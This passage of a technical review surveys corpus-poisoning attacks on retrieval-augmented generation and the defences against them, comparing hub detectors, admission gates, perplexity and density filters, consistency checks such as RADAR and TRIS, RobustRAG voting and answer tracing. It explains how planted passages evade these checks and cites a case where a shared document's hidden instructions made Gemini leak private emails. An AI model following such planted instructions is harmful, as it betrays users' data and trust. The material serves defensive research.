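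### A worked example

Suppose a corpus has 20,000 passages and an audit runs 10,000 queries with k = 10. The queries return 100,000 results, so the mean is 5 hits per passage. Suppose the median is 3 and the MAD is 2, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 2, or about 2.97. The queries are sorted into 20 clusters, and the table shows four invented passages.

| Passage | Hits | z | Where the hits come from |
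|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 134 | 18 clusters, almost equally (H ≈ 0.96) |
| B | 60 | 19 | One cluster (H = 0) |
| C | 20 | 5.7 | One cluster, all 20 queries about one product |
| D | 1 | −0.7 | One query |

An auditor should read Passage A first because it appears in the results for 4% of all queries, and few texts could be useful for so many different subjects. Passage B also has an extreme score, but it may be a good FAQ entry about resetting passwords, retrieved for many differently worded versions of the same question.

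Passage C could be the product's manual or an attack on everyone who asks about that product. Its score is far lower than B's, and many harmless passages in the corpus may score higher. Passage D looks like thousands of others, so if an attacker planted it for that one query, an auditor could not tell from its count.

### Passages that no query retrieves

The same counts also reveal neglected passages. Azzopardi and Vinay (2008), in *Retrievability*, wanted to measure how a search system affects people's access to the documents in a collection. Their measure adds up a document's results over a large set of queries Q:

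r(d) = Σ_{q∈Q} w_q · f(rank of d for q, c)

The weight w_q is the likelihood of the query, c is the lowest rank that users look at, and f gives the value of appearing at a particular rank. If every query has a weight of 1, and f is 1 for the top k ranks and 0 otherwise, r(d) is the k-occurrence of d. According to *Retrievability in an Integrated Retrieval System* (2023), the original experiments used frequent single words and word pairs from the collection as queries, which are much shorter than most questions to a RAG system.

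Researchers usually summarise the scores with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. With n counts sorted from lowest to highest as x₁ to x_n, it is:

G = 2(Σ i·xᵢ) / (n Σ xᵢ) − (n + 1)/n

The Gini coefficient, G, is 0 when all passages appear equally often and close to 1 when one passage takes every place. In the earlier example of ten passages, where three appear twice, four appear once and three never appear, G is 0.42 although the skewness is 0. G therefore reflects neglected passages that skewness can miss.

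G also depends on the size of the audit. In the earlier case where a thousand queries leave at least 95% of a store without a hit, G is at least 0.95 however good the retriever is. Coefficients are comparable only between audits with the same number of queries, the same k and a corpus of similar size.

Even then, unequal counts are not necessarily a fault. In *T-Retrievability*, Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025) ran 101,093 real Bing queries on MS MARCO to compare five retrieval systems, giving more weight to higher ranks. The inequality coefficient ranged from 0.39 for SPLADE, which learns how much weight to give each word, to 0.47 for BM25. SPLADE also found relevant passages most reliably, and BM25 least. The calculation probably excluded passages that were never retrieved, because even retrieving 100 random passages per query would give a coefficient of about 0.5 over the whole collection.

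Chang, Meng and Ganguly argue that a good retriever should return some documents more often than others because they are relevant to more questions. When they sorted the queries into 5,000 topics and calculated the coefficient for each topic, SPLADE had the highest average instead of the lowest. One coefficient for a whole corpus is therefore a poor measure of its health, though a sudden rise could show that something has changed.

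Kim and colleagues use a simpler measure, the share of passages that at least one query retrieves. They tested one medical and four financial collections, retrieving three passages per query (k = 3). In each collection, all the queries together retrieved between 13% and 38% of the passages, although four of the five collections had enough queries for every passage to be retrieved. Some passages were probably irrelevant to the questions, and Kim and colleagues note that boilerplate may not be worth covering. But coverage reached only 25% in the medical collection, where a language model had written questions to retrieve neglected passages. Similar patient records may have pushed one another out of the top three results.

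*Popularity Bias in Vector Retrieval*, a practitioner's blog post that gives no data, suggests testing a neglected passage by using its own text as the query. If the search is exact and uses cosine similarity, and the same model embeds questions and passages, the passage must score 1 and rank first, unless duplicates tie with it. If it doesn't appear in the results, the likely causes are many duplicates, an approximate index that missed it, or a separate model for questions. Passing the test shows that the index can return the passage, but not that a user's question would retrieve it.

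### Reading the flagged passages

The table lists common patterns, their likely causes, and what an operator could do about each. The causes are uncertain because different ones can produce the same counts.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hits from most clusters, and the text is garbled, contains instructions or makes an unrelated claim | Attack | Quarantine it, find out who added it and check their other documents |
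| Hits from most clusters, and the text is a menu, a footer, a legal notice or blank | Boilerplate or faulty text extraction | Remove it from the source text and rebuild the index |
| Several near-identical passages appear for the same queries | Duplicates | Keep one current copy |
| Hits from several related clusters, and the text defines terms or introduces a subject | Glossary or overview | Keep it, but limit how many places its document can take |
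| Hits from one cluster, and the text answers those queries | Useful page | Keep it and make sure it stays up to date |
| Hits from one cluster, and the text does not answer the queries or contradicts other sources | Attack on a topic, or a page that repeats common search terms | Check the claims and their origin, then remove or rewrite it |

*Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) lists three common sources of repeated text: duplicate documents, large overlaps between passages and boilerplate. Operators can fix all three by changing how they prepare documents. Deleting only the flagged copy would not fix the cause, so the text could return with the next update.

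It is unclear how often glossaries become hubs. *Popularity Bias in Vector Retrieval* names glossaries, company overviews and old FAQ entries as typical hubs. Pathak and Sharma, however, found almost the same hub scores for 1,500 definitions and overviews as for random documents. The AUROC, the probability that a random definition or overview scores above a random document, was 0.52, barely above chance. But they had already excluded natural hubs from the definitions and overviews, so the comparison does not show how many hubs are definitions or overviews.

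When a short help page is retrieved too often, the best remedy may be to improve the passages it displaces. If those passages lack the product's name or the words users type, another poor match would take the help page's place if it were removed.

A planted passage can make a false claim in ordinary prose, and a reviewer who doesn't know the subject may mistake it for a useful page. The passage's provenance (the record of where it came from and who could have written it) may then be more informative than its text.

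### Cisco's test with planted hubs

Habler and colleagues tested Cisco's detector on three collections of about 5,000 items each. They planted ten hubs in a set of food photographs, ten in a set of everyday photographs and five in FiQA, the collection of financial texts. They used Zhang and colleagues' method, but optimised the vectors directly instead of altering pictures or writing texts. Each scan ran 10,000 queries with k = 20.

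The test measured the detector's success within an alert budget, the share of items that a person will inspect, starting with the highest scores. With a budget of 0.2%, or ten items, the detector found nine of the ten hubs in each photograph collection. With 0.4%, it found all ten, but half of the alerts were false. In FiQA, the five highest-scoring items were the five planted hubs.

The report also claims that the detector found every hub with a budget of 0.1%. This is impossible for the photographs, because that budget allows only five or six alerts and there were ten hubs. In a separate test on the food photographs, the detector found 50% of the hubs at that budget. At 0.2% in the same test, the z-score alone found eight hubs, and adding the spread across clusters brought this to all ten. The complete detector found only nine, so its additional checks did not help in this case.

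One of those checks adds random noise to the queries and counts the hits again. Habler and colleagues treat steady counts as a sign of a hub. The counts of their optimised hubs changed by less than 4%, but those of hubs placed at averages of document embeddings changed by up to 68%. They say the check caught these unsteady hubs, although their formula would usually give an unsteady passage a lower score. By that formula, the noise in 512 dimensions was also about 3.4 times as long as the query vector (0.15 × √512), so the result is weak evidence about small changes in wording.

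Detection became harder as planted passages made up more of the corpus. The table gives the AUROC of the z-score, which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

| Collection | Up to 2% planted | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Everyday photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
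| Financial texts | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Computer code | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Medical abstracts | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The decline is partly arithmetic. If planted passages make up a share f of the corpus and fill every place in the results, their retrieval count is on average 1/f times the corpus mean. At a 2% share, they average 50 times the mean, but at 30% they average only 3.3 times, which many natural hubs exceed. Habler and colleagues consider shares of 10% to 30% unlikely and suggest that an operator would notice so many new documents anyway.

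### One million clean passages

To estimate false alarms, Habler and colleagues scanned one million MS MARCO passages without planting anything. The 99th percentile score was 2.3, and the 99.9th was 5.0. No passage scored as high as 10. Since their planted hubs scored between 13 and 17, they recommend investigating anything above 10.

Those hubs were planted in the other, much smaller collections, so the experiment does not show what a hub in MS MARCO would score. The scale of the scores may also differ. If the scan again used 10,000 queries and k = 20, passages averaged about 40 hits in the small collections and 0.2 in MS MARCO. At least 80% of the MS MARCO passages would then have had no hits, so the median and MAD would both be 0. To check the threshold of 10, researchers would have to plant hubs in MS MARCO and scan it with the same settings.

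The choice between a budget and a threshold affects the workload. A budget of 0.1% always produces 1,000 alerts in a corpus of a million passages, even if nobody has attacked it. A threshold of 10 would have produced none here, but it could miss hubs if scores are lower in a large corpus.

### Screening passages before they enter the index

A hub can do harm between its arrival and the next scan. Pathak and Sharma therefore calculate a hub score for each new document before the system makes it searchable. Their admission gate uses a fixed set of M test queries, called sentinels. For each sentinel q_j, it stores τ_j, the similarity of the passage currently in the last of the k places. A new document d would enter that top-k if its similarity to q_j were higher than τ_j, so its score is the share of sentinels for which this happens:

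h(d) = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[d · q_j > τ_j]

The expression in square brackets counts as 1 when true and 0 when false. The gate quarantines a document whose score reaches a threshold θ.

The main test used 100,000 passages on finance, medicine and science, 5,571 sentinels and k = 10. Pathak and Sharma chose the threshold θ so that the gate would flag about 1% of a separate sample of clean documents. This gave θ = 0.0007, so the gate quarantined a document if it would enter the top ten for about four sentinels. The sentinels included none of the questions used to make the attacks.

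| Documents | Share quarantined |
|---|---|
| Planted vectors aimed at all subjects | 100% |
| Planted vectors aimed at one topic, main setting | 100% |
| Planted texts made with HotFlip | 91% on average, 79% to 100% over five runs |
| Natural hubs | 86% |
| Random documents from the corpus | 1.2% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1.1% |
| Wikipedia articles on other subjects | 0% |

The gate flagged 862 of the 1,000 natural hubs in the corpus, largely because of how Pathak and Sharma defined them. They selected the 1% of passages with the highest k-occurrence, then set the gate to stop documents with roughly the highest 1% of scores on a very similar measure, so most natural hubs had to fall above the threshold. Natural hubs also seem to cause most of the false alarms. The 862 flagged hubs make up 0.86% of all passages, and the gate flagged 1.2% of random passages.

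On a second corpus of general web and encyclopaedia texts, the gate flagged 94% of natural hubs. It stopped every planted vector that was still effective, compared with 92.5% to 100% on the first corpus, depending on the attack's settings. With four of the five embedding models, it caught all the vectors aimed at one topic, but with E5-large it caught only 58%.

False alarms would far outnumber attacks in normal use. If 10,000 new documents arrive in a month and one is an adversarial hub, a false-alarm rate of 1.2% produces about 120 false alarms for one true alarm. Someone then has to read about 121 documents, or the business can delete them automatically and may lose some of its most useful pages. The check takes only 0.9 of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to add a document.

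Pathak and Sharma keep a periodic scan as a backup because the sentinels cannot represent every question. In their main test, the gate's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with a full count over all queries.

### Why the two studies disagree about topics

A hub aimed at one topic can have a modest overall count, as passage C did in the worked example, so Habler and colleagues recommend scanning each topic separately. Pathak and Sharma found that the separate scans added nothing reliable.

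Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs aimed at particular topics alongside 15 harmless hubs that appeared for all kinds of queries. They allowed the detector ten alerts. When it scanned all the queries, every alert flagged a harmless hub, so it found none of the planted ones. When it scanned only queries from the target topic, it found them all.

The scores had separated the topic hubs well even in the general scan, with an AUROC of 0.995. In a collection of 5,000, this still leaves an average of 25 clean passages ranked above each planted one, enough to use up a budget of ten. The detector failed because the budget was too small, as Habler and colleagues point out.

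The admission gate quarantines everything that reaches its threshold, with no limit on how much it can quarantine. Harmless hubs therefore cannot displace planted ones, but most of the harmless hubs are quarantined too. The threshold was also very low. A vector that reached 25% of the queries about its topic still reached 1.1% of all queries, about 15 times the threshold, and the gate caught 92.5% of such vectors. The gate missed most vectors only when their reach fell to 7% of their topic's queries.

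Pathak and Sharma attribute this to anisotropy. The average query on each topic points partly in the same direction as the average of all queries, so a vector that moves towards one topic also moves closer to others. In their main tests, they could not find a vector that scored high within one topic and low elsewhere.

One exception was a narrow medical collection about COVID-19, represented by only 50 queries, where an effective hub could escape both the general and the topic-based gate. The topic-based gate did worse there because legitimate documents in such a narrow field are also retrieved for many of the same queries. Scanning by topic can also raise false alarms elsewhere. With one small embedding model, it flagged 33% of the definitions and overviews.

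Operators who can inspect only a few passages should therefore scan important topics separately, if they have enough queries for each. Separate scans help less when operators use a low threshold and can review every passage above it.

### Attacks that leave no hub

An audit that looks for hubs misses passages aimed at a single question. PoisonedRAG plants several passages for one question, and the blocker documents that Shafran and colleagues tested appeared only for their own questions. In the worked example, such a passage would have one hit if the audit happened to include its question and none otherwise. Lowering the threshold to one hit would not help, because it would flag at least half of all the passages, which have three hits or more. Pathak and Sharma exclude these attacks from their study, and Habler and colleagues list attacks with few hits among the limits of their detector.

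An attacker can also reach many questions without creating a hub. On HotpotQA, each passage that Suo and colleagues planted blocked about five questions on average. Five hits is also the average in the worked example, so such a passage would be hard to pick out by its hit count. A passage tied to a trigger word is equally hard to find, because it appears in the results only if one of the audit's queries contains that word.

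In Cisco's announcement of its detector, Chang, Habler and Narajala cite three incidents as evidence of the danger. In one, a shared Google document with hidden instructions made Gemini leak private emails and files. In another, researchers used a single document to make Microsoft 365 Copilot give false answers. In the third, they say, researchers created hubs to deliver malicious software that works through AI systems. Their descriptions of the Gemini and Copilot incidents don't indicate that either document appeared for many unrelated questions, so a search for hubs might have missed both.

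Some broad attacks also escape detection. Li and colleagues tested a detection-based filter against their planted vectors, and it worked for some of their four levels of access but not others.

Repeating the audit with the same queries can reveal an attack that a single scan would miss. If someone edits a document to push it out of the results, as Li, Cao and colleagues tried to do, it should appear for fewer queries than before. If a frequently retrieved page suddenly loses most of its hits, an operator can check its edit history and restore the earlier version.

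## Which defences keep poisoned passages out of the answer?

Hub scans and admission gates miss passages aimed at a single question. Other defences check who wrote a passage, how it reads, whether it agrees with the other retrieved passages, or whether it caused a wrong answer. Few act before the passage is in the corpus. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of 64 attacks begin by adding text to the corpus, but only four of 56 defences protect or repair the corpus, and two of those four work after an incident.

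### Who may add a passage

With write control, the operator lists the accounts, folders or websites whose documents may enter the corpus and holds everything else for review. Because this method checks a document's source instead of its text, it can stop a fluent false claim as easily as a garbled one. It takes staff time, and it suits a company's manuals better than a corpus of web pages or customer reviews, which is useful largely because strangers can write to it. It fails when an attacker takes over an approved account or an approved author copies a false claim in good faith.

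Provenance records let the operator apply similar rules later. If every passage carries its source, author and date, the operator can limit each source to one place in the top-k. This stops an attacker from taking five places with one account, but not with five accounts. Xu and colleagues describe two systems that strengthen such records. D-RAG decentralises provenance and access control, and Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to link an answer to its evidence. Cryptography can show where a passage came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is true. Another system, RA-RAG, gives credible sources more weight in a vote on the answer, so a new source would start with little weight even if it were right.

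Duplicate removal compares hashes and keeps one copy of each text. It takes very little computation and stops repeated notices from filling the top-k. It does little against PoisonedRAG because the attack's five passages per question differ in wording. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* that GPT-3.5 answered no questions correctly under that attack, and that it answered only 13% to 21% correctly after duplicate removal.

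### Hybrid search, reranking and a larger k

Hybrid search merges a dense and a lexical ranking, which helps when a poisoned passage ranks well in only one of them. A common way to merge them gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) points for each list. A passage tuned for the dense retriever might rank first there and be missing from the lexical list, for a score of 1/61, or 0.016. A gold passage in fifth place on both lists scores 2/65, or 0.031, and ranks above it. But a planted passage that copies the question may come first on both lists and score 0.033. Hybrid search should therefore work better against passages tuned for many questions than against those written for one. This is an inference from the arithmetic and from BM25's resistance to Zhong and colleagues' passages, not the result of a test of hybrid search as a defence.

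A reranker can push down text that matches a question only superficially, although the four rerankers that Tamber and Lin tested often failed to do this when the text repeated the question. Rerankers offer little protection against false passages that are relevant to the question, because they score only relevance.

A larger k brings back gold passages that were just below the cut-off, but it does much less against a planted passage that ranks first. In *RADAR*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) placed poisoned text at chosen ranks and had a DeepSeek model answer current-events questions from RealTimeQA. Text at rank 1 produced the attacker's answer for 57% of questions with ten passages and 53% with 50. At rank 25 the figure was 26%, and at rank 50 it was 12%. The rank of the poisoned text therefore mattered more than the amount of clean text around it. Longer contexts also take more compute,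 but several of the filters below need the extra candidates.

### Filtering by perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, where p(tᵢ) is the probability of token tᵢ given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ))

A perplexity filter removes passages whose perplexity is above a threshold. It catches many of the strings that HotFlip produces but fails against claims that a language model wrote in ordinary prose. In tests by Cheng and colleagues on Natural Questions, a filter that scored whole passages missed 41% of PoisonedRAG's texts. When there was no attack, it flagged 20% of clean passages.

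Their own system, RAGuard, looks for passages that are partly strange. (Other projects share the name, including a benchmark of misleading web pages.) It retrieves 3k passages instead of k, splits each into two parts and calculates the logarithm of the perplexity of each part. It then compares the results with those of 1,000 texts drawn at random from the corpus, and deletes a passage that meets any of three conditions:

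- The difference between the two parts is among the highest or lowest 2.5%.
- The higher of the two values is among the top 2.5%.
- The similarity to the question is among the top 2.5%.

RAGuard sends the k best remaining passages to the generator. On the three usual collections, it missed 4% to 8% of PoisonedRAG's texts and wrongly flagged 3% to 10% of clean ones. GPT-3.5 then answered at least 97% of questions correctly. That seems high, since PaLM 2 reached only 70% to 83% on clean corpora in the original PoisonedRAG experiments. RAGuard uses the small model GPT-2, so it adds no calls to a large model.

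The third condition cannot work exactly as the paper describes. In Natural Questions, the most similar 2.5% of the corpus is about 67,000 texts, and the 15 best matches would nearly always be among them, so the filter would delete almost every retrieved text. The low false-positive rates suggest that this threshold was set in some other way in the experiments.

Cheng and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee. If x is the probability that a retrieved passage is poisoned and survives the filters, and x is below ½, they state that accuracy is at least 1 − exp(−ck), with c = (½ − x)²x/3. But c is never more than 1/162, so for k = 5 the guaranteed minimum accuracy is at most about 3%. The evidence for RAGuard therefore comes from its experiments, in which accuracy began to fall once the attacker planted more than seven passages per question, because most questions had no more than five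 relevant clean texts to replace them.

### Filtering by repeated words

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a different trace of the same attack. A PoisonedRAG passage has to match the question and state an answer within a few dozen words, so it is unusually dense in both. Their system, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately. It then counts the words in the passage that are similar in meaning to words in the question or in that answer:

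density = occurrences of matching words / number of different words in the passage

FilterRAG deletes passages with a density of 0.2 or more. A passage with 12 matches and 50 different words has a density of 12/50, or 0.24, so FilterRAG would delete it. The table shows how the threshold affected GPT-4 on MS MARCO. With clean passages, GPT-4 answered 85.1% of the questions correctly.

| Threshold | Poisoned share of the passages kept | Attacker's answer given | Correct answers |
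|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 20% | 76.4% |
| 0.4 | 54.0% | 32% | 46.2% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28.0% |

With a density threshold of 0.1, the filter stopped nearly all the poisoned text, but accuracy fell by more than 20 points because it also removed clean passages. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, trains a classifier on density, perplexity and two other measures, so nobody has to choose a threshold. On the same test, it reached 84.9% accuracy, and the attack succeeded on 6% of questions.

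Edemacu and colleagues used an artificial test set, retrieving two poisoned and two clean passages for every question and keeping up to two. A system that attackers rarely target would gain little from the defence but would still lose the clean passages it deletes by mistake. They also tested only against the PoisonedRAG attack, and they leave the overhead of running the small model on every passage for later work.

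### Grouping passages that resemble each other

An attacker who plants several passages for one question usually makes the same claim in all of them. *TrustRAG* (2025) uses k-means to divide the embeddings of the retrieved passages into two clusters and treats an unusually dense cluster as suspicious. A single planted passage forms no cluster, so for that kind of attack it uses ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, to compare the passages' wording. A second stage compares the remaining passages with the model's own knowledge. But clean passages about one fact also resemble each other, and Cheng and colleagues found that TrustRAG flagged between 21% and 47% of clean texts when there was no attack.

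*GuardRAG* (2026) retrieves extra passages, removes duplicates and then deletes suspicious clusters, without extra calls to a language model. It reduced the success of several attacks on three collections. The paper lists two limitations that apply to clustering in general. When only a few poisoned passages are retrieved, they form too weak a cluster to detect, and the filter may delete unpoisoned documents that agree closely.

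### RADAR: keeping the most consistent set

RADAR compares what the passages claim, not how similar they look. A language model first writes a short answer from each passage alone. A second model then scores how far each pair of answers agree or contradict each other. From these scores, RADAR chooses which passages to keep by minimising a total cost:

E(y) = Σᵢ [yᵢFᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)Sᵢ] + Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ|yᵢ − yⱼ|

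Here yᵢ is 1 if the system keeps passage i and 0 if the system deletes it. Sᵢ is the penalty for deleting the passage, which is high when other passages agree with it and it ranks near the top. Fᵢ is the penalty for keeping the passage, which is high when it contradicts passages that many others support. Mᵢⱼ is the penalty for keeping only one of passages i and j when they agree.

In an invented example with three passages, A and B agree, and C contradicts both. S is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for A, B and C, F is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and the penalty for separating A from B is 0.9. Deleting only C gives a total penalty of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, compared with 1.1 for keeping all three and 1.8 for keeping only C. RADAR therefore deletes C. It uses a standard algorithm called min-cut to find the choice with the lowest total penalty without trying every combination. With the same values, RADAR would also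 delete C if A and B were the planted passages and C the genuine one.

On RealTimeQA with k = 10 and poisoned text at rank 1, RADAR cut the attack's success rate from 57% to 11% and raised accuracy from 38% to 70%. When there was no attack, accuracy was 75% both with and without RADAR. RADAR makes one model call per passage and compares every pair, so 50 passages require 50 short answers and 1,225 comparisons.

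RADAR can also carry its previous answer over to the next search as an extra piece of evidence. If π is the earlier support for that answer and L the average support from the new passages, the updated belief is:

πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L))

With π = 0.8, belief in the established answer falls to 0.63 when L is 0.3 and to 0.31 when L is 0.1. A few contradicting passages therefore weaken that answer, while broad contradiction can overturn it. Chen, Lyu and colleagues tested this on 500 questions whose answers change over time. With poisoned text at rank 1 of 50, the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time, compared with 53.2% against an undefended system that kept all earlier passages. A true update that first appears in a single source may still lose to the old answer until other sources repeat it.

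### TRIS: three filters in sequence

*TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks. The first embeds the 50 retrieved passages with a different model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second deletes a passage if its first 20 tokens largely repeat the question. The third has a language model answer the question without documents, then deletes passages that strongly contradict its answer and give no sign of a genuine update.

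The first two layers reduced the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. Accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the clean system on Natural Questions and within 6 on MS MARCO, but 16 points below it on HotpotQA. The table shows what each layer contributed on Natural Questions.

| Layers in use | Attack success, copied question | Attack success, HotFlip | Added time per question |
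|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% | none |
| 1 | 33% | 57% | 0.01 s |
| 2 | 4% | about 71% | 0.01 s |
| 3 | 68% | about 71% | 2.9 s |
| 1 and 2 | 3% | 53% | 0.01 s |
| 1 and 3 | 11% | 27.8% | 2.3 s |
| All three | 9% | 27.8% | 15.2 s |

Almost all the protection against copied questions comes from the second layer, a simple comparison of words. Adding the third layer to the other two made the result slightly worse, because that layer sometimes deleted clean passages. The first layer was designed to use a different embedding model, but Munir and colleagues also report that this made no significant difference.

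With only five passages retrieved (k = 5), the attack succeeded against TRIS for 85% to 93% of questions. The paper attributes this to the clustering, which is unreliable with so few passages. Another possible reason is that TRIS passes on the unfiltered results if its filters delete everything, and five planted passages can easily fill all five places.

Attackers who know a filter can often adapt to it. In this test, adapted attacks succeeded for 32% of Natural Questions queries against two layers of defence and 15% against three. Under these attacks, the third layer added 16 to 19 seconds per question. In a comparable test, RADAR's figures changed by at most three percentage points.

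RAGuard's similarity rule, FilterRAG's density score and TRIS's second layer all penalise text that closely matches the question. Good help pages also match the question closely, especially if the system stores each heading with its answer, so operators of support sites should test these filters on their own FAQ entries before switching them on.

### RobustRAG: a vote among isolated answers

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that leaves poisoned passages in the results but limits their influence. It divides the passages into groups, for example one passage per group, and has the generator answer from each group alone. A planted passage then cannot make the generator disregard passages in other groups, because the generator does not see them together. One version extracts keywords from these answers and gives the generator only the frequent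 ones for the final answer. Another combines the generator's next-token predictions from each group.

The keyword version can come with a guarantee. Suppose ten isolated answers include six with the right keyword, and a keyword needs three votes to count. An attacker who replaces two passages removes at most two of the six votes, so the right keyword keeps at least four. A false keyword gains at most two votes and stays below the threshold, provided that none of the honest answers contained it. In general, let r be the original votes for the right keyword, f the honest votes for the false one, m the number of replaced passages and t the threshold. The right keyword survives and the false one fails if:

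r − m ≥ t and f + m < t

With three replaced passages, both keywords could have three votes, so the guarantee no longer holds. An attacker who supplies seven of the ten retrieved passages controls the result. PoisonedRAG typically supplies all five passages when k = 5, so the vote needs a larger k or a limit on passages per source.

RobustRAG's guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, which none of the filters above can offer, but it covers only some questions. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the proof ensures a correct answer against a limited number of poisoned passages. Xu and colleagues report certified accuracy of 69% to 71% on a multiple-choice version of RealTimeQA and 31% to 38% on the open version. Actual attacks usually do less damage than the worst case. In the RADAR experiments, which used a different generator, RobustRAG answered 62% of open questions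 correctly when the top-ranked of ten passages was poisoned.

Isolation also makes some correct answers harder to find, because a question may need facts from two passages. When Chen, Lyu and colleagues had a DeepSeek model write biographies without an attack, RobustRAG scored 60.4 for accuracy, compared with 77.2 for the undefended system. Munir and colleagues also found that RobustRAG calls the generator 31 to 36 times per question.

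### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Once a user reports a wrong answer, the operator knows which question to examine and which claim to look for. According to Xu and colleagues, RAGOrigin scores each passage's responsibility from how it was retrieved and how it affected the response, while RAGForensics traces the answer to the responsible passages. RAGForensics does this by asking a language model about the passages, but it can't prevent the first wrong answer and depends on someone noticing the error.

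Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for the attacker's answer before anyone reports it. Their system, TRACE, measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the probability that the model will begin with "Yes, the answer is:". For a token with input vector xᵢ and that opening phrase y:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖

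TRACE takes the gradient with respect to xᵢ. It collects the five most influential tokens from each passage, ignoring words from the question, and keeps terms that recur in at least three or four of the five passages. It then replaces the opening phrase with each of those terms in turn and repeats the measurement. If influential tokens recur again, it raises an alert.

With sensitive settings, TRACE detected over 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks on nearly all the models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it detected slightly more attacks than RAGForensics and took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 9. With balanced settings, it detected 88% of attacks on average but also raised an alert for 13% of clean questions. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% when at least three honest passages supported the right answer, though this test had only 17 questions. TRACE detects agreement between passages, so it would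 probably miss a single planted passage. It also needs the model's gradients, which companies that sell access to closed models do not normally provide.

Cui and Liu trace errors to a stretch of characters within a passage. Their system, RAGCharacter, logs each question, the retrieved passages and the exact text that went into the prompt. After an error is reported, it masks suspicious stretches one at a time, runs the generator again and checks whether the error disappears. This works with closed models and lets the operator remove one planted sentence while keeping the rest of a useful page. The masking test is harder when several planted passages contain the same claim, because the others can still produce the same answer when one is masked. It also needs a log from the time of the error, since a new search may return different passages.

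### Attack scope and honest minority sources

Only two of the 56 defences that Xu and colleagues reviewed target attacks on unknown future questions, and both protect private data rather than the accuracy of answers. Many of the table's entries on broader attacks are therefore deductions from how a defence works. An honest minority source is a correct source that most of the retrieved passages contradict.

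| Defence | Attacks it addresses | Effect on honest minority sources |
|---|---|---|
| Write control and provenance | All scopes, if the attacker lacks an approved account | Delays or downgrades unknown authors |
| Duplicate removal | Any attack that relies on identical copies | Stops copies from outnumbering them |
| Hybrid search | Mainly topic-wide and universal attacks on a dense retriever | Helps them if they share rare words with the question |
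| Reranking | Some off-topic passages, in attacks of any scope | Keeps them if they are relevant |
| Larger k | Attacks of any scope with few or low-ranked passages | Gives more of them a place |
| Perplexity threshold | Garbled text, whatever its scope | May delete unusual writing |
| TrustRAG, GuardRAG | One question, several similar passages | Usually spares lone sources, but may delete a small group that agrees |
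| RAGuard | One question, and garbled text of any scope | May delete close matches to the question |
| FilterRAG | One question, with dense repetition | May delete short, direct answers |
| RADAR | One question, while false claims are in the minority | Tends to delete them |
| TRIS | One question, especially if the passage copies it | May delete those outside the largest cluster or in conflict with the model's knowledge |
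| RobustRAG | One question, up to a fixed number of passages | Ignores answers with too few votes |
| TRACE | One question, several passages with the same answer | Usually ignores them |
| RAGForensics, RAGOrigin, RAGCharacter | Any scope, after someone reports an error | Leaves them alone unless someone reports a true answer as false |

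## How far can the published numbers be trusted?

Most published success rates come from tests that use about 100 questions per collection, poisoned passages that the researchers generated or copied from earlier work, and automatic scoring. Changing one of these can shift a result by tens of percentage points, even with the same attack and defence.

### Attacks on a corpus with more correct answers

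Zhang and colleagues' benchmark compares 13 attacks and seven defences under the same conditions, with Contriever as the retriever, five retrieved passages and GPT-4o mini as the generator. It covers five collections and two enlarged versions of each. The enlarged versions contain extra passages, written by GPT-4o mini, that support the correct answer. The medium version adds five per question and the large one adds 30. Each extra passage starts with the question, as PoisonedRAG's false passages do.

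The table gives the success rates in the original, medium and large versions. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions and SQuAD of reading-comprehension questions.

| Collection | PoisonedRAG, black-box | CorruptRAG, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% / 11% / 3% | 88% / 50% / 20% |
| HotpotQA | 81% / 20% / 5% | 99% / 47% / 12% |
| MS MARCO | 81% / 30% / 8% | 96% / 66% / 44% |
| BoolQ | 65% / 35% / 11% | 91% / 48% / 18% |
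| SQuAD | 91% / 21% / 4% | 96% / 65% / 33% |

Part of the drop occurred because other passages crowded out the poisoned ones. On Natural Questions, the PoisonedRAG passages took 96% of the top-five places in the original corpus, 48% in the medium version and 19% in the large one. Drawing at random from all the passages that began with the question would give similar shares of 50% (5 out of 10) in the medium version and 14% (5 out of 35) in the large one. The false passages that reached the context also had less effect, because most of the passages around them were now correct.

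The results confirm that attacks depend on a shortage of gold passages, but they probably overstate the protection that a corpus with many of them offers, because the extra passages contained the exact question, which ordinary pages rarely do.

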